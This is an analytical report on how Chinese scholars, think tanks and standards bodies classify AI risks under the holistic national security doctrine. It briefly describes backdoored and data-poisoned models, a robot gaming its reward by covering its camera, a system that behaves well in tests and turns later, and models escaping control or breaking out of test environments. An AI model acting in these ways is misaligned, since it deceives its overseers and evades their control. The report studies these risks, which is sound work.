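# How Chinese national security scholars write about artificial intelligence

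## The doctrine, the vocabulary and the institutions behind the writing, from 2014

Chinese researchers who write about artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of state security work at the Communist Party's schools for officials, at research institutes close to the government and in university departments. Nearly all of them start from the holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观), a doctrine that Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, announced in 2014. It joins politics, the economy, the military, culture, technology and a growing number of other fields in one security system. Researchers who apply it to AI have to explain which of those fields AI threatens, and how. They usually cite leaked data, hostile ideas, and technology that foreign suppliers can cut off. It is less settled whether the list should include AI systems that humans can no longer direct or stop.

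### What Xi proposed

Xi presented the concept on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a new Party body. *A Holistic View of National Security* (Xi, 2021), the official English version of the speech, sets out an order among the kinds of security, with the people's security as the ultimate goal, political security as the fundamental task, economic security as the foundation, and military, cultural and public security as the means of guarantee. China is also to promote international security. Xi then asked officials to give equal attention to things they might otherwise trade off, such as internal and external security, and named eleven fields for the new system to cover. They included science and technology, as well as information, but not AI, which the government later added by name.

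The doctrine's name is hard to translate into English. A later official translation, Xi (2025), *A Holistic Approach to National Security*, uses "approach" instead of "view", and other translators replace "holistic" with "comprehensive", "overall" or "total". Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, notes that "national" could equally be translated as "state", since the same Chinese word appears in the name of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

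Chinese academics took up the concept within months. Liu (2014), in *非传统的总体国家安全观* (roughly, "The non-traditional holistic national security concept"), compared it with the "new security concept", a set of principles about trust and equality between states that Chinese officials had promoted since the turn of the century. Liu argued that the older concept dealt only with security abroad, while the government's thinking about national security as a whole stayed traditional. Traditional security means protecting the state's political order and territory, above all against armed force. Non-traditional security includes terrorism, epidemics, cross-border crime and natural disasters. Liu rated Xi's concept higher because it applied one way of thinking to both. That breadth also makes room for AI, because a technology can count as a security problem without an armed attack.

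### The people's security and the Party's

Official doctrine makes the people's security the goal and political security the fundamental task, and it holds that the two cannot be separated. The government's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (Foreign Languages Press, May 2025) describes the Party, the people and the country as an inseparable whole. It defines political security as the security of state power and of the political system, which for China means above all keeping the Communist Party in government. A question-and-answer primer from the Chinese Academy of Sciences quotes Xi as saying that national security ultimately serves the people's interests and that political security is the fundamental guarantee of those interests. The primer adds that without political security, security in other fields is impossible.

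Greitens, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, more bluntly calls political security essentially regime security. Under either description, the government wants officials to plan security in every other field from the standpoint of political security, and to stop non-political risks from turning into political ones. An author who follows that instruction will look beyond the direct harm from an AI system and also consider the unrest that a wave of AI-assisted fraud or a large loss of jobs might set off.

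Xi also tied security to economic growth. In 2014 he called development the foundation of security and security the precondition for development, and officials have since turned this into a slogan about two wings of one body and two wheels of one drive. In 2020 the Party leadership made joint planning of the two a guiding idea for the five-year plan that began in 2021, according to a 2024 article by the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, in the Party's theoretical journal (published in English as *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*). For AI, the pairing justifies regulation, since a dangerous technology can damage growth, and equally justifies moving fast, since a country that falls behind is insecure. The Chinese text of the 2025 white paper acknowledges that China still depends on others for some key core technologies, but the English column beside it leaves this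 out.

The balance between development and security at any given time is open to argument. Greitens saw it tilting towards security in 2023, as leaders who had once put growth first now spoke of security as the prerequisite for it. AI may be an exception. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide, that the leadership was alarmed in the same period by the gap with the United States that ChatGPT exposed. He says it reconsidered how much control to assert over technology companies and put the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Both accounts can be true, since under the doctrine the leadership must pursue development and security together but decides the proportion.

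The concept has gained official standing since 2014. Legislators wrote it into the National Security Law of 2015, the Party congress of 2017 added it to the Party's constitution, and the report to the congress of 2022 was the first with a separate section on national security. *President Xi Jinping's remarks on national security* (2026), which the state broadcaster CGTN published on the anniversary of the speech, credits the concept with "providing fundamental guidance" for security work. A scholar at a Party or state institution can therefore debate where AI fits under the doctrine but has little room to question the doctrine itself.

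### The Commission

The Party's Central Committee decided to create the Central National Security Commission in November 2013. Xi said then, in an explanation the Chinese Academy of Sciences primer reproduces, that China faced pressure at home and abroad at the same time and that its existing security arrangements could not cope. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* adds that Xi wanted to take the security apparatus out of his rivals' hands. He has chaired the Commission from the start, with other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top ruling group, as his deputies. The Commission is a Party organ that coordinates ministries and agencies, and Greitens reports that subordinate commissions have appeared down to the county level.

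Little else about it is public. The Asia Society's analysts say the director of the Party's General Office runs its office, but Greitens thought in 2023 that it was unclear whether Cai Qi, who directed the General Office, held the post. The Party has not published the National Security Strategy for 2021 to 2025 either. Scholars in China therefore write from speeches, short official summaries of meetings and set phrases, and much of their work explains what new phrases mean. For example, when the expression "new security pattern" came into use, a researcher named Chen Xiangyang published an article on where it came from and why the country needed it.

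At the Commission's meeting of 30 May 2023, participants called for better "security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence", according to *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The report puts the phrase right after a call to safeguard political security and does not list the AI risks the participants had in mind.

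### Anquan: one word for safety and security

English separates safety, the absence of accidental harm, from security, protection against an adversary. Chinese ordinarily uses one word, anquan (安全), for both. The entry *安全* in the online dictionary Chinese Notes gives "safe; secure" and lists safety valves and traffic safety alongside national security and security bureaus.

In the sentence "Companies must guarantee AI anquan" (企业必须保障人工智能安全), anquan can be translated as "safety" or "security". An English reader will associate "AI safety" with systems that malfunction or slip out of control, and "AI security" with hackers and stolen models. The Chinese sentence allows both readings. Under the holistic concept, it can also mean that AI must not endanger the state or the Party, which neither English phrase suggests.

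Official translators render *anquan* as both "safety" and "security", even within a single sentence. The white paper's preface, in the Foreign Languages Press edition, describes China's approach as "centered on the safety of the people, grounded in political security", and both nouns are *anquan*. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also used two English words for *anquan* in the title of a Chinese standard for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or images. They translated the first as "cybersecurity" and the second as "safety", as in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. They also warned readers that the draft dealt mainly with keeping AI systems from producing content that the Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power.

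In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI anquan, which their English version translated as "AI safety and security". Some Western analysts took it as a sign that Chinese developers share the international worry about catastrophic AI risks. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) objects that ten of the seventeen signatories had also contributed to Chinese standards on AI anquan, which put violations of "core socialist values" at the top of a list of 31 risks. This evidence shows that AI anquan in China includes political content, but not that it is limited to it. Sheehan reports that the internet regulator's subordinate bodies have lately widened their attention to cyberattacks and loss of human control. The term alone therefore doesn't show which risks an author means.

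### Who writes, and for whom

The Central Party School in Beijing trains cadres, the officials of the Party and the state, and its staff write mainly for them. They usually discuss what the doctrine requires in practice of somebody who runs a county or a ministry department. For example, in a survey of Chinese commentary on security, Lau (2025) reports that You Zhibin, a scholar at the school, recommended spelling out how national security education should work at each administrative level and providing it to cadres, students, technical experts, company staff and the general public.

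The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large think tank in Beijing, is closer to the security apparatus. Foreign sources agree that it belongs in some way to the Ministry of State Security. Aftergood (2011), in *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center*, summarises a profile by US government analysts, who described CICIR as an affiliate of China's top intelligence agency and noted that Chinese media rarely acknowledge this. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy writing, calls CICIR a bureau of the ministry. The sources disagree on the bureau's number. Lau gives it as the eleventh, while an older Federation of American Scientists page, *Eighth Bureau*, gives it as the eighth. The ministry may have renumbered its bureaus in between, or one of the two sources may be wrong.

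CICIR has made itself the leading interpreter of the holistic concept. It runs a research centre on the concept, directed by Chen Xiangyang, which Greitens calls the country's first and pre-eminent one, and in 2021 it published a series of books on the subject. It also publishes open journals, but some of its writing goes only to the leadership. Lee (2020), in *China's think tanks*, recounts a press report about an internal CICIR paper that warned Beijing, early in the coronavirus pandemic, of a wave of hostility that could tip relations with the United States into confrontation. The Federation of American Scientists' page describes an internal journal that went to provincial, army and ministerial readers one to several months before the open quarterly appeared. That page is old and the practice may have changed, but it is a reason to treat CICIR's open articles on AI as the public part of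 a larger output. Some of these articles address the top leadership directly. In one cited by Lau, CICIR's Fu Xiaoqiang recommends closer coordination between the National Security Commission and the Party's commission for science and technology.

University scholars write first for students and fellow academics, and second for officials. Centres of this work include the University of International Relations in Beijing and Jilin University in the north-east, where Xiao Xi heads an institute for development and security and writes about how AI affects state power and public opinion. According to Lau, Xiao was a founding member of the State Council panel that reviews national security studies as an academic discipline, and central agencies and the provincial Party have endorsed more than 40 of Xiao's reports.

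Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) brings together different kinds of experts. CISS's *The 66th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2023) reports on a meeting about generative AI held on 31 May 2023, with speakers from the technology companies Baidu and iFLYTEK and participants from two military universities and CICIR. The centre published the report in English, which suggests that it is meant for foreign specialists as well as Chinese ones.

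The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a useful comparison because its work is technical. It sits under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Sheehan lists it among the bodies that set standards and carry out testing, evaluation and certification. Its natural readers are regulators, standards committees and companies. In *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019), translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, CAICT's researchers ask for libraries of test samples, evaluation tools and a certification platform, where a Party School author would ask for vigilance and leadership. They still reflect the doctrine, listing the monitoring of public opinion among AI's benefits and the security of the political system among the things it puts at risk.

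## The first classifications of AI risk, 2018 to 2021, and the split between endogenous and derivative security

In September 2018 CAICT's security institute published its *AI Security White Paper*, an early attempt by a body close to the government to say what AI anquan covers. The paper defined the term broadly to include reducing the dangers of immature technology and malicious use, applying AI to cybersecurity and public safety, and building a management system to keep AI development steady. According to DigiChina's translation, the useful applications include helping people review harmful online content quickly, so better censorship tools count as progress in AI anquan.

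The researchers sorted the dangers into six classes. Four concern cyberspace:

- cybersecurity, which takes in flaws and backdoors in networks and in the software used to train models, as well as attacks that make use of AI
- data security, meaning biased or tampered training data and leaks of private information
- algorithmic security, meaning defective models and decisions that nobody can explain
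- information security, meaning mainly the use of AI to spread harmful content

They expected problems in cyberspace to spread to the rest of society as AI merged with the economy, so they added the categories of societal security (structural unemployment, ethical damage, physical injury) and national security (threats to the military and the political system).

These classes overlap because some describe causes and others describe effects. An enemy's tampering with the training data of a military system, for example, falls under both data security and national security. Even within cybersecurity, AI is sometimes the target of an attack and sometimes the weapon.

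None of the six classes covers AI that people can no longer control. CAICT's researchers knew the idea, since they mention Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the Asilomar Principles, a 2017 list of rules for beneficial AI. They also recommend making AI more consistent with human values. But they treat the move from specialised to general intelligence as a goal for countries to work towards together, and by "controllable" development they mostly mean that China should overcome the bottlenecks in its own AI industry.

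CAICT has kept revising its approach, mainly for companies. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (roughly, "Research report on AI safety governance"), CAICT (2026) argues that older methods of managing network and data security do not fit AI, because AI's risks take more varied forms, defences are still experimental and testing is harder.

### Fang Binxing's three parts

In the 2020 book *人工智能安全* ("AI Security"), Fang Binxing divides the subject more simply, into AI that assists security (助力安全), endogenous security (内生安全) and derivative security (衍生安全). Fang is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a senior chief scientist at the state-owned China Electronics Corporation. AI that assists security is roughly what CAICT called security applications, such as software that detects intruders on a network. Endogenous security concerns weaknesses in the AI system itself. Derivative security concerns the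 harm the system does elsewhere, through misuse or failure.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), including Fang, give the most compact English-language account of endogenous security in the chapter *AI Security*. They divide an AI system into data, framework (the software engineers use to build and train models), algorithm, model and operation, and argue that a vulnerability in any one of these can cause a security problem in the whole system.

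In the chapter, part of the English-language book he edited, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety*, Fang (2025) calls the three parts "AI for security", "AI security" and "AI safety". He splits anquan in two, using "security" for threats to the AI and "safety" for harm it may cause. English-speaking researchers do not always divide the terms this way. Many would call a model that has learned the wrong goal a safety problem, although the fault lies inside the model.

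Fang also analyses the "artificial intelligence actant", his term for an AI system that acts, and proposes a "safety hoop" and methods of assessment for it. An actant can hurt people directly, for instance by steering a vehicle, whereas a system that only labels photographs can hurt them only through somebody who relies on the label. AI that escapes control therefore fits most naturally under derivative security in Fang's scheme, because the machine is harming people.

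In Chinese cybersecurity literature, "endogenous security" often means nearly the opposite of what it means in writing about AI. AI authors use it for a system's own weaknesses, while the engineer Wu Jiangxing uses it for protection that comes from a system's architecture. In his designs, several differently built components do the same job and the system compares their results, which exposes an attacker who has corrupted one of them. This report uses the AI authors' meaning.

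### Three cases

The clearest endogenous case is poisoned training data. Xinmin Weekly (2020), a Shanghai magazine, quotes an account of a face-recognition model that an attacker has trained to associate a pair of glasses with one person. The model identifies that person correctly, and a test would show nothing wrong. But when a stranger puts on the same glasses, the model identifies him as the first person. This backdoor is in the model before anyone uses it. Engineers can in principle remove it by cleaning the data and retraining the model.

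If an AI model controlling entry to a power station wrongly admits a stranger, the resulting risk to the energy supply is a derivative security problem. The model's error is an endogenous security problem, so the same event can carry either label, depending on whether an author describes the cause or the result.

A deepfake used for fraud seems to pose a derivative risk instead. Suppose a criminal copies a manager's face and voice and tells an accountant on a video call to transfer money. The software has done what its designers intended, so there is no endogenous flaw to repair. The harm can also extend beyond fraud. The magazine describes Zao, a face-swapping app that became a sensation in a day and left the app stores a day later, and warns that a fake speech by a national leader could threaten social stability or even national security.

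Derivative security connects AI to the fields of the holistic national security concept. In *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks*, Fang, Shi Jinqiao, Wang Zhongru and colleagues (2021) describe how attacks such as highly realistic impersonation affect political, economic, social and defence security. They recommend that China both defend itself and build equivalent capabilities of its own.

One attempted deepfake fraud can involve all three parts of Fang's scheme. The criminal's use of the fake face is a derivative risk. If the face fools a bank's face-recognition system, the bank's AI also has an endogenous weakness. If the bank then buys software to detect fakes, that is AI assisting security.

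An agent with a badly specified goal is the hardest to classify. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever its camera shows no mess could cover the camera. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, uses a cleaning robot to make the point in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (roughly, "From two-stage control to four-stage avoidance"). The example goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others. Chinese specialists knew the paper, and the bibliography of a later Chinese book with the same title as Fang's lists it alongside CAICT's white paper and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*.

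No attacker has tampered with the robot, and its data and software may have no faults. The mistake is in the instruction, which the robot has followed too literally. The flaw is endogenous if one stretches "algorithm" or "model" to include the goal, but one could also classify it by the damage and call it derivative. An author who calls the problem endogenous will expect the developers to fix it, while one who calls it derivative is more likely to ask a regulator to limit where the robot may work.

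Fang's collaborators have since changed the second label. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (roughly, "Risk analysis and response strategies for large language models"), Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin, Chen Jiyun and colleagues (2025), with Fang as a co-author, argue that risk in these models arises from their internal complexity and from their interaction with the outside. They call the two sides endogenous security and application security. The new label describes when things go wrong, instead of where the harm ends up as "derivative" did. AI and human experts together break down real incidents on standard "risk label cards", and the team then grades the risks as high, medium or low.

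### Uncontrollable AI in the early writing

Several Chinese authors wrote about uncontrollable AI in these years, though most worked outside the security schools and treated it as a future problem. In *人工智能应用的安全风险及法律防控* (roughly, "Security risks of AI applications and their legal control"), Zhang Min and Li Qian (2018), from the law faculty of Northwestern Polytechnical University, ranked the threat to human security above disruption to social order and harm to individuals. They thought increasingly intelligent machines could overturn the security of humanity as a whole. Even so, they proposed that the law keep treating AI as a tool, and that it leave some applications free, restrict others and prohibit the rest.

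In the same year, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang separated near worries about AI from distant ones, playing on Confucius's saying that people who give no thought to what is far off will soon have worries close at hand. The near worries are ethical problems with machines that exist or soon will. The distant ones concern the fate of humans if machines acquire minds of their own. Weng, at the Party School, was still using Zhao's distinction in 2025.

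Wang Yanyu (2020), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was more pessimistic in *人工智能风险研究* ("AI risk research"). Wang considered strong AI the major future risk and doubted that existing governance could contain it, arguing that ethical constraints fail, companies do not govern themselves and researchers treat no area of research as forbidden. In response, Wang proposed a new academic specialism in machine risk.

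The most detailed early treatment came from computer scientists. Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi and colleagues (2021) wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* together with Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two senior figures at Peking University. Gao had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. Their subject is strong AI (强人工智能), a single system that could handle many kinds of intelligent behaviour, and they see three sources of risk in it:

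- Nobody can explain the model. A doctor who does not know what a diagnostic system took into account can judge its reliability only from statistics.
- Algorithms and hardware are unreliable. The authors recall a European rocket that failed because its hardware could not hold a number as long as the software produced.
- An autonomous consciousness could be uncontrollable. Humans may control the first version of a system, but a system that designs its own improvements could soon pass beyond human understanding.

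The paper then proposes assessing a system by its capability, motivation and behaviour. Capability becomes critical when computers can design intelligence without human help. Motivation matters because a weak system may obey and a stronger one may not, a possibility the paper discusses using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, the "treacherous turn". On behaviour, the paper compares humans to a principal who has hired an agent, except that this agent can adapt its strategy using its own analysis and knowledge. Good conduct in early tests is therefore poor evidence of how it will act later.

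They argue that because engineers cannot read a system's values in its code, they should set explicit rules for what it may do, monitor its actions and interrupt it when it breaks those rules. They also recommend choosing the system's motives before it becomes powerful.

The paper's weak point is that it treats consciousness as the source of uncontrollability, which makes the danger look remote and makes it hard to test for. Its argument about testing does not depend on consciousness, because a system without any inner life could pass its tests and still behave differently once it has more capability or more freedom to act.

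Liu and colleagues also complained that Chinese academics and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to the security of general AI. Their paper came out of a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on AI security and "independent and controllable" (自主可控) development, where "controllable" refers to China's command of the technology. Fang's article on cyberattacks appeared in the same journal issue. One research programme thus covered both control over AI systems and control over their supply.

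On 25 September 2021 the National New Generation AI Governance Specialist Committee, an expert body under the Ministry of Science and Technology, issued ethical norms for AI that addressed a milder form of control. The norms require that people be free to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from it and to halt the system at any time, so that AI always stays under human control. They assume that the system will stop when told to. Four years later, Chinese authors had still not defined loss of control for AI, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

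### The national frameworks

In September 2024 National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published version 1.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance with no legal force of its own. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners has posted the Chinese text with an English version. TC260 divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise in its application. "Inherent" translates *neisheng*, which is also translated as "endogenous", but the word "derivative" does not appear in the headings. The official English text, reprinted in SESEC (2025), a newsletter on Chinese standards for European readers, again uses both "safety" and "security" for *anquan*.

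The thirteen inherent risks fall under models and algorithms, data, and systems. They include the danger that certain countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, even though that would be a foreign government's decision rather than a flaw in an AI system. The thirteen application risks fall under the network, the real world, cognition and ethics.

| Case | CAICT's classes, 2018 | Fang's scheme, 2020 | National framework 1.0, 2024 |
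|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Data security | Endogenous | Inherent, under data |
| Deepfake used for fraud | Information security | Derivative | Application, network domain |
| Agent with a badly specified goal | Algorithmic security is the nearest | Endogenous in cause, derivative in effect | Application: real-world domain for an accident, ethical domain for an escape |

The agent appears in two places because the drafters separate two kinds of lost control. In the real-world domain, they use the ordinary word, *shikong* (失控), for a system such as a self-driving car that goes wrong because of misuse or an outside attack. The ethical domain ends with the last of the 26 risks, "the risk of escaping control in the future" (未来脱离控制的风险). The drafters say they cannot rule out that AI will acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.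 They give this risk no countermeasure of its own. They propose two technical measures for the ethical domain, one to prevent discrimination and the other to provide emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and similar fields.

In version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, TC260 kept the endogenous and application classes of risk and added a derivative class (衍生) for the wider social and ethical effects of using AI. It moved the item on AI escaping control into this class, with the other ethical risks. "Derivative" is narrower here than in Fang's scheme, because deepfake fraud now counts as an application risk. TC260 also added a fifth principle that applies to the whole framework, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control.

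The latest edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), keeps the three classes and the fifth principle. The English version translates *yansheng* as "secondary" in the heading for the risks and "derivative" in the heading for the safeguards. The Chinese text has about six pages on application risks and about two on derivative risks. A separate nine-page appendix sets out a risk framework for managing AI agents, which fitted worst into the earlier schemes.

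The preface to version 3.0 treats uncontrollable AI as a nearer prospect. It says that AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively, and that people should watch whether its development will outrun human foresight and control. It doesn't mention consciousness, which Liu and colleagues and version 1.0 had both relied on. Officials do not always follow the framework's classes. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports a five-part list from Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Wang lists model control separately from the technology's inherent flaws, and cites advanced models that broke out of their test environments and entered real computer systems.

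The emphasis in the press is partly different. Economic Daily (2026) welcomed version 3.0 under a headline about safety governance protecting industrial innovation. TC260's drafters say they follow the principle of strengthening risk awareness and ensuring that AI is "safe and controllable" (安全可控). Xi used that phrase at the 2026 World AI Conference, according to a People's Daily (2026) article on building a safe and controllable system of AI development. In 2018, CAICT used the same expression for chips, sensors and basic algorithms that China could make itself.

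## National security studies becomes a discipline, 2018 to 2026, and what its textbooks say about AI

The Education Ministry was turning the holistic concept into a university subject while CAICT's researchers and Fang Binxing were classifying AI risks. National security studies (国家安全学) now has its own code in the state's list of academic disciplines, and universities must offer a basic course on national security. The ministry's early documents for the subject barely mention AI, but by 2025 AI was the theme of a student competition that ten universities launched together.

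### From textbook to degree

The subject is older than the ministry's interest in it. Liu Yuejin of the University of International Relations in Beijing, whom Chinese colleagues often call the field's founder, edited a textbook called *国家安全学* ("National Security Studies") in 2004. In 2014 he compared the holistic concept with earlier Chinese thinking. In a 2018 article, Liu and Song Xiyan argued that China had the main framework of a national security system, but that researchers still had to work through every concept, measure and activity within it.

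On 9 April 2018 the Ministry of Education issued *教育部关于加强大中小学国家安全教育的实施意见* (roughly, "Opinions on strengthening national security education in schools and universities"). The ministry called for national security studies to become a first-level discipline, the upper tier in China's classification of degrees, and promised a guidance outline and new textbooks. It also asked editors to strengthen coverage of six kinds of security in existing school subjects: political, economic, territorial, social, ecological and cyber. The list did not include AI or technology in general.

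On 30 December 2020, the Ministry of Education and the State Council's Academic Degrees Committee raised national security studies to a first-level discipline. Their joint notice, which Henan University of Technology reprinted in a staff digest, created an "interdisciplinary" category with two first-level disciplines, national security studies and integrated circuits. Xinhua's report of 14 January 2021 focused on integrated circuits and presented the change as a way to train people who could solve China's "chokepoint" (卡脖子) problem, its dependence on foreign suppliers who can cut it off.

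Some universities had set up specialisms in the subject under older disciplines before the notice. *Based in China and Embracing the World*, by Tang Shiqi, Yu Tiejun and Qi Haotian of Peking University (2022), lists them. Three of the universities used the name "national security studies": the University of International Relations placed it under political science, the People's Public Security University under policing, and Southwest University of Political Science and Law under law. Peking University taught national security strategy and management, and Nanjing University taught national security data management as a branch of library and information science. The subject therefore took on the habits of several professions, and computing was not prominent among them.

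The Ministry of Education later added national security studies to its catalogue of bachelor's degrees, on 19 March 2024, for enrolment that year. The Ministry of State Security publicised the addition on its social media account, as the state-run news site Huanqiu (2024) reported in *国家安全部:代码“1402”,开始招生!* (roughly, "Ministry of State Security: code '1402' starts enrolling"). The number is the discipline's code.

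According to the South China Morning Post's *National security studies are going mainstream in China*, more than a dozen universities set up national security departments within about five years, including seven general universities with no special link to policing or defence. The newspaper also quotes experts who fear that graduates will adopt a "securitised" mindset, in which ordinary matters look like threats. Graduates who think this way would tend to list many dangers from AI, though the mindset would not determine which ones.

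Tang and colleagues wanted national security studies to be a discipline in its own right, not just a combination of older ones. They compared it to architecture, which draws on materials science, design, art and mechanics but has its own standards. They also described how more than 400 American universities set up programmes in counter-terrorism and homeland security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and concluded that the content of the subject follows the threats a country perceives at the time. AI is not among the specialisms that, early in 2022, they expected the discipline to develop. Their list runs from security theory and intelligence analysis to climate, the oceans, biology, food, energy, public health, terrorism, networks and data. One of the three, Qi Haotian, works on national security and technological change, so the omission is unlikely to come from ignorance of the technology.

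### The 2020 guidance outline

The Education Ministry's guidance outline, which Xinhua's *China releases guidelines on national security education* (2020) reported that October, sets out what schools and universities should teach. Each stage of schooling should in principle include at least 32 class hours on national security, and the university course must carry at least one credit. The main text describes the fields of national security, and a long appendix breaks each field into teaching points and gives the age at which teachers should introduce them.

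AI has no chapter. The ministry listed twelve established fields and a group of "new-type" fields (新型领域安全): space, the deep sea, the polar regions and biology. It described these fields as constantly expanding, and scholars later argued over whether the group should include AI.

The outline mentions AI only once, in the appendix, under military security. University students are to learn that the struggle in new security fields "such as space, cyberspace and AI" is becoming sharper and more complicated. This treats AI as a new security field, although the chapter on new-type fields leaves it out. The outline presents AI only as something states compete over and does not discuss what AI might do by itself.

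The outline nevertheless covers most of the harms that Chinese authors now connect with AI, under other headings. Primary school pupils learn about telephone and online fraud. From junior secondary school, pupils learn that false information online can mislead people about values, and that critical infrastructure contains too few Chinese-made products. The section on science and technology warns that others control core technologies China needs. University students also study how to guard against technology's "double-edged sword" effect. A teacher could easily have added deepfakes or imported AI chips under these headings.

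A system that humans cannot stop would have been harder to fit in. The drafters did use the word *shikong* (loss of control), but to teach senior secondary pupils that scientific data and technological resources are at risk of slipping out of control. The worry is who ends up holding these national assets. The drafters did not draw on CAICT's list of AI risks, which was already two years old.

### The reader for university students

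University teachers now also have a national reader for students, *国家安全教育大学生读本*. Southeast University in Nanjing used it in an online course in spring 2025, according to its course description, *通识选修课 MOOC《当代大学生国家安全教育》课程介绍*. Five lecturers from the People's Police University taught the 32-hour course, which covered the reader's main points in an introduction and ten chapters. The chapters deal with the theory of the holistic concept, the protection of each key field, and what students should do in practice.

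The ten chapters leave little space for AI. They also have to explain the theory and the duties of students, so they cannot give a chapter to each of the sixteen fields already listed in the 2020 outline. If AI appears, it almost certainly shares a chapter with other fields. The course description is weak evidence on whether students read about loss of control, because it names no individual field and no AI risk, but it is clearer about the course's purpose. The lecturers want students to adopt "bottom-line thinking", which means preparing for the worst case, and to turn awareness of security into action. A detailed account of how an AI system fails would be out of place in this kind of civic education.

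### What the 2025 competition asked students to study

A student competition is more revealing, because its organisers had to say which questions about AI interested them. In April 2025 the University of International Relations and Capital Normal University published *2025年首届“智安杯”大学生国家安全案例大赛竞赛手册* (roughly, "Handbook of the first Zhi'an Cup student case competition on national security"). The theme was "AI and national security". The State Council's review panel for the discipline and the office of the Beijing Party committee's national security commission acted as advisers. Teams of up to five could win 5,000 yuan, and the organisers planned to pass cases of practical value to the authorities for reference.

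The organisers gave separate topic guides to humanities and engineering students. The humanities guide has eight headings, apart from a catch-all for other topics:

- political security, including how to detect AI that manipulates public opinion
- public security, including biased algorithms and the social effects of lost jobs
- the governance of new technologies, including flaws in chips, data and models
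- the international balance, including technological monopolies and autonomous weapons
- social ethics, including the effect of AI on Chinese culture and values
- the prediction of security risks
- financial security, including market crashes set off by interconnected trading algorithms
- law, with twelve suggested topics from self-driving accidents to face recognition

The last heading contains some surprisingly open questions. One is how far the law should let counter-espionage agencies use AI for large-scale analysis of public opinion, and how to balance this against citizens' rights. The guide also asks for workable legal clauses and penalties on transparency, fairness and controllability, based on the ethical norms of 2021. A team could have used this topic to study what happens when a system does not stop on command, though the guide doesn't suggest it.

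Engineering students received a more optimistic list. Seven of its eight headings concern AI as a tool for defending networks, protecting data, watching financial markets, running infrastructure, maintaining social stability, teaching security and guarding against disease. Under biosecurity, for example, the organisers proposed software that predicts epidemics or identifies new pathogens from their genes, but not research into whether the same software could help somebody design a pathogen. The remaining heading, on the "endogenous security" of AI and large models, covers ways the technology itself might fail. Here the organisers asked for methods to find hidden backdoors, detect prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions, and test how well a model withstands poisoned data.

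No topic in either guide deals with AI that escapes human control. Autonomous weapons come closest, but the organisers wanted to know how international law could bind the states that build them. Students could have entered a project on loss of control under "other topics", but the handbook's examples of a good case are a forged video of a national leader's speech that might cause a diplomatic crisis, and a tool for detecting deepfakes.

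The omission is more telling because TC260's first national framework, published seven months earlier, had included AI escaping control. The organisers covered much of the rest of that framework, from biased algorithms to model backdoors. A one-year competition is a small sample, and they may have wanted projects that undergraduates could finish in two months. Still, the organisers had official standing in the discipline, and their two topic guides on AI and national security left the risk out.

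### A proposal from safety engineering

Another group of Chinese academics came to the subject from work on safety in factories and mines and on fire prevention. One of them is Wu Chao, who works on safety science at Central South University in Changsha. *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines* (Wu, Wang and Shi, 2026) proposes a set of new degrees. Wu, Wang and Shi complain that universities set up safety subjects only after a technology has spread, and they want to set up the new ones earlier. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either security or safety, and their paper, which is in English, translates it as "security and safety", shortened to "SS".

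They propose three disciplines:

- **Intelligent System SS** would study the AI system itself, including faulty algorithms, poisoned data and attacks on hardware.
- **SS Intelligence Engineering** would study how to use AI to prevent accidents, crime and disasters.
- **Intelligent Domain Risk Governance** would study the new problems that AI creates for society, such as deepfakes, discrimination and the manipulation of opinion.

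This is close to Fang's three-part scheme, although they do not cite him. Their example is a car. Specialists in intelligent systems would make the on-board AI hard to deceive through its sensors, safety engineers would choose a suitable AI and match it to the vehicle, and governance specialists would write the standards and insurance terms for when it fails.

Part of the plan already exists. Wu and colleagues report that a January 2024 official guide to postgraduate degrees introduced a specialism in intelligent security and safety within safety science and engineering, which is a separate first-level discipline from national security studies. There is no undergraduate version yet. China's degree system therefore places the safety of AI in the engineering discipline that studies industrial accidents, and national security studies covers AI as one topic among many.

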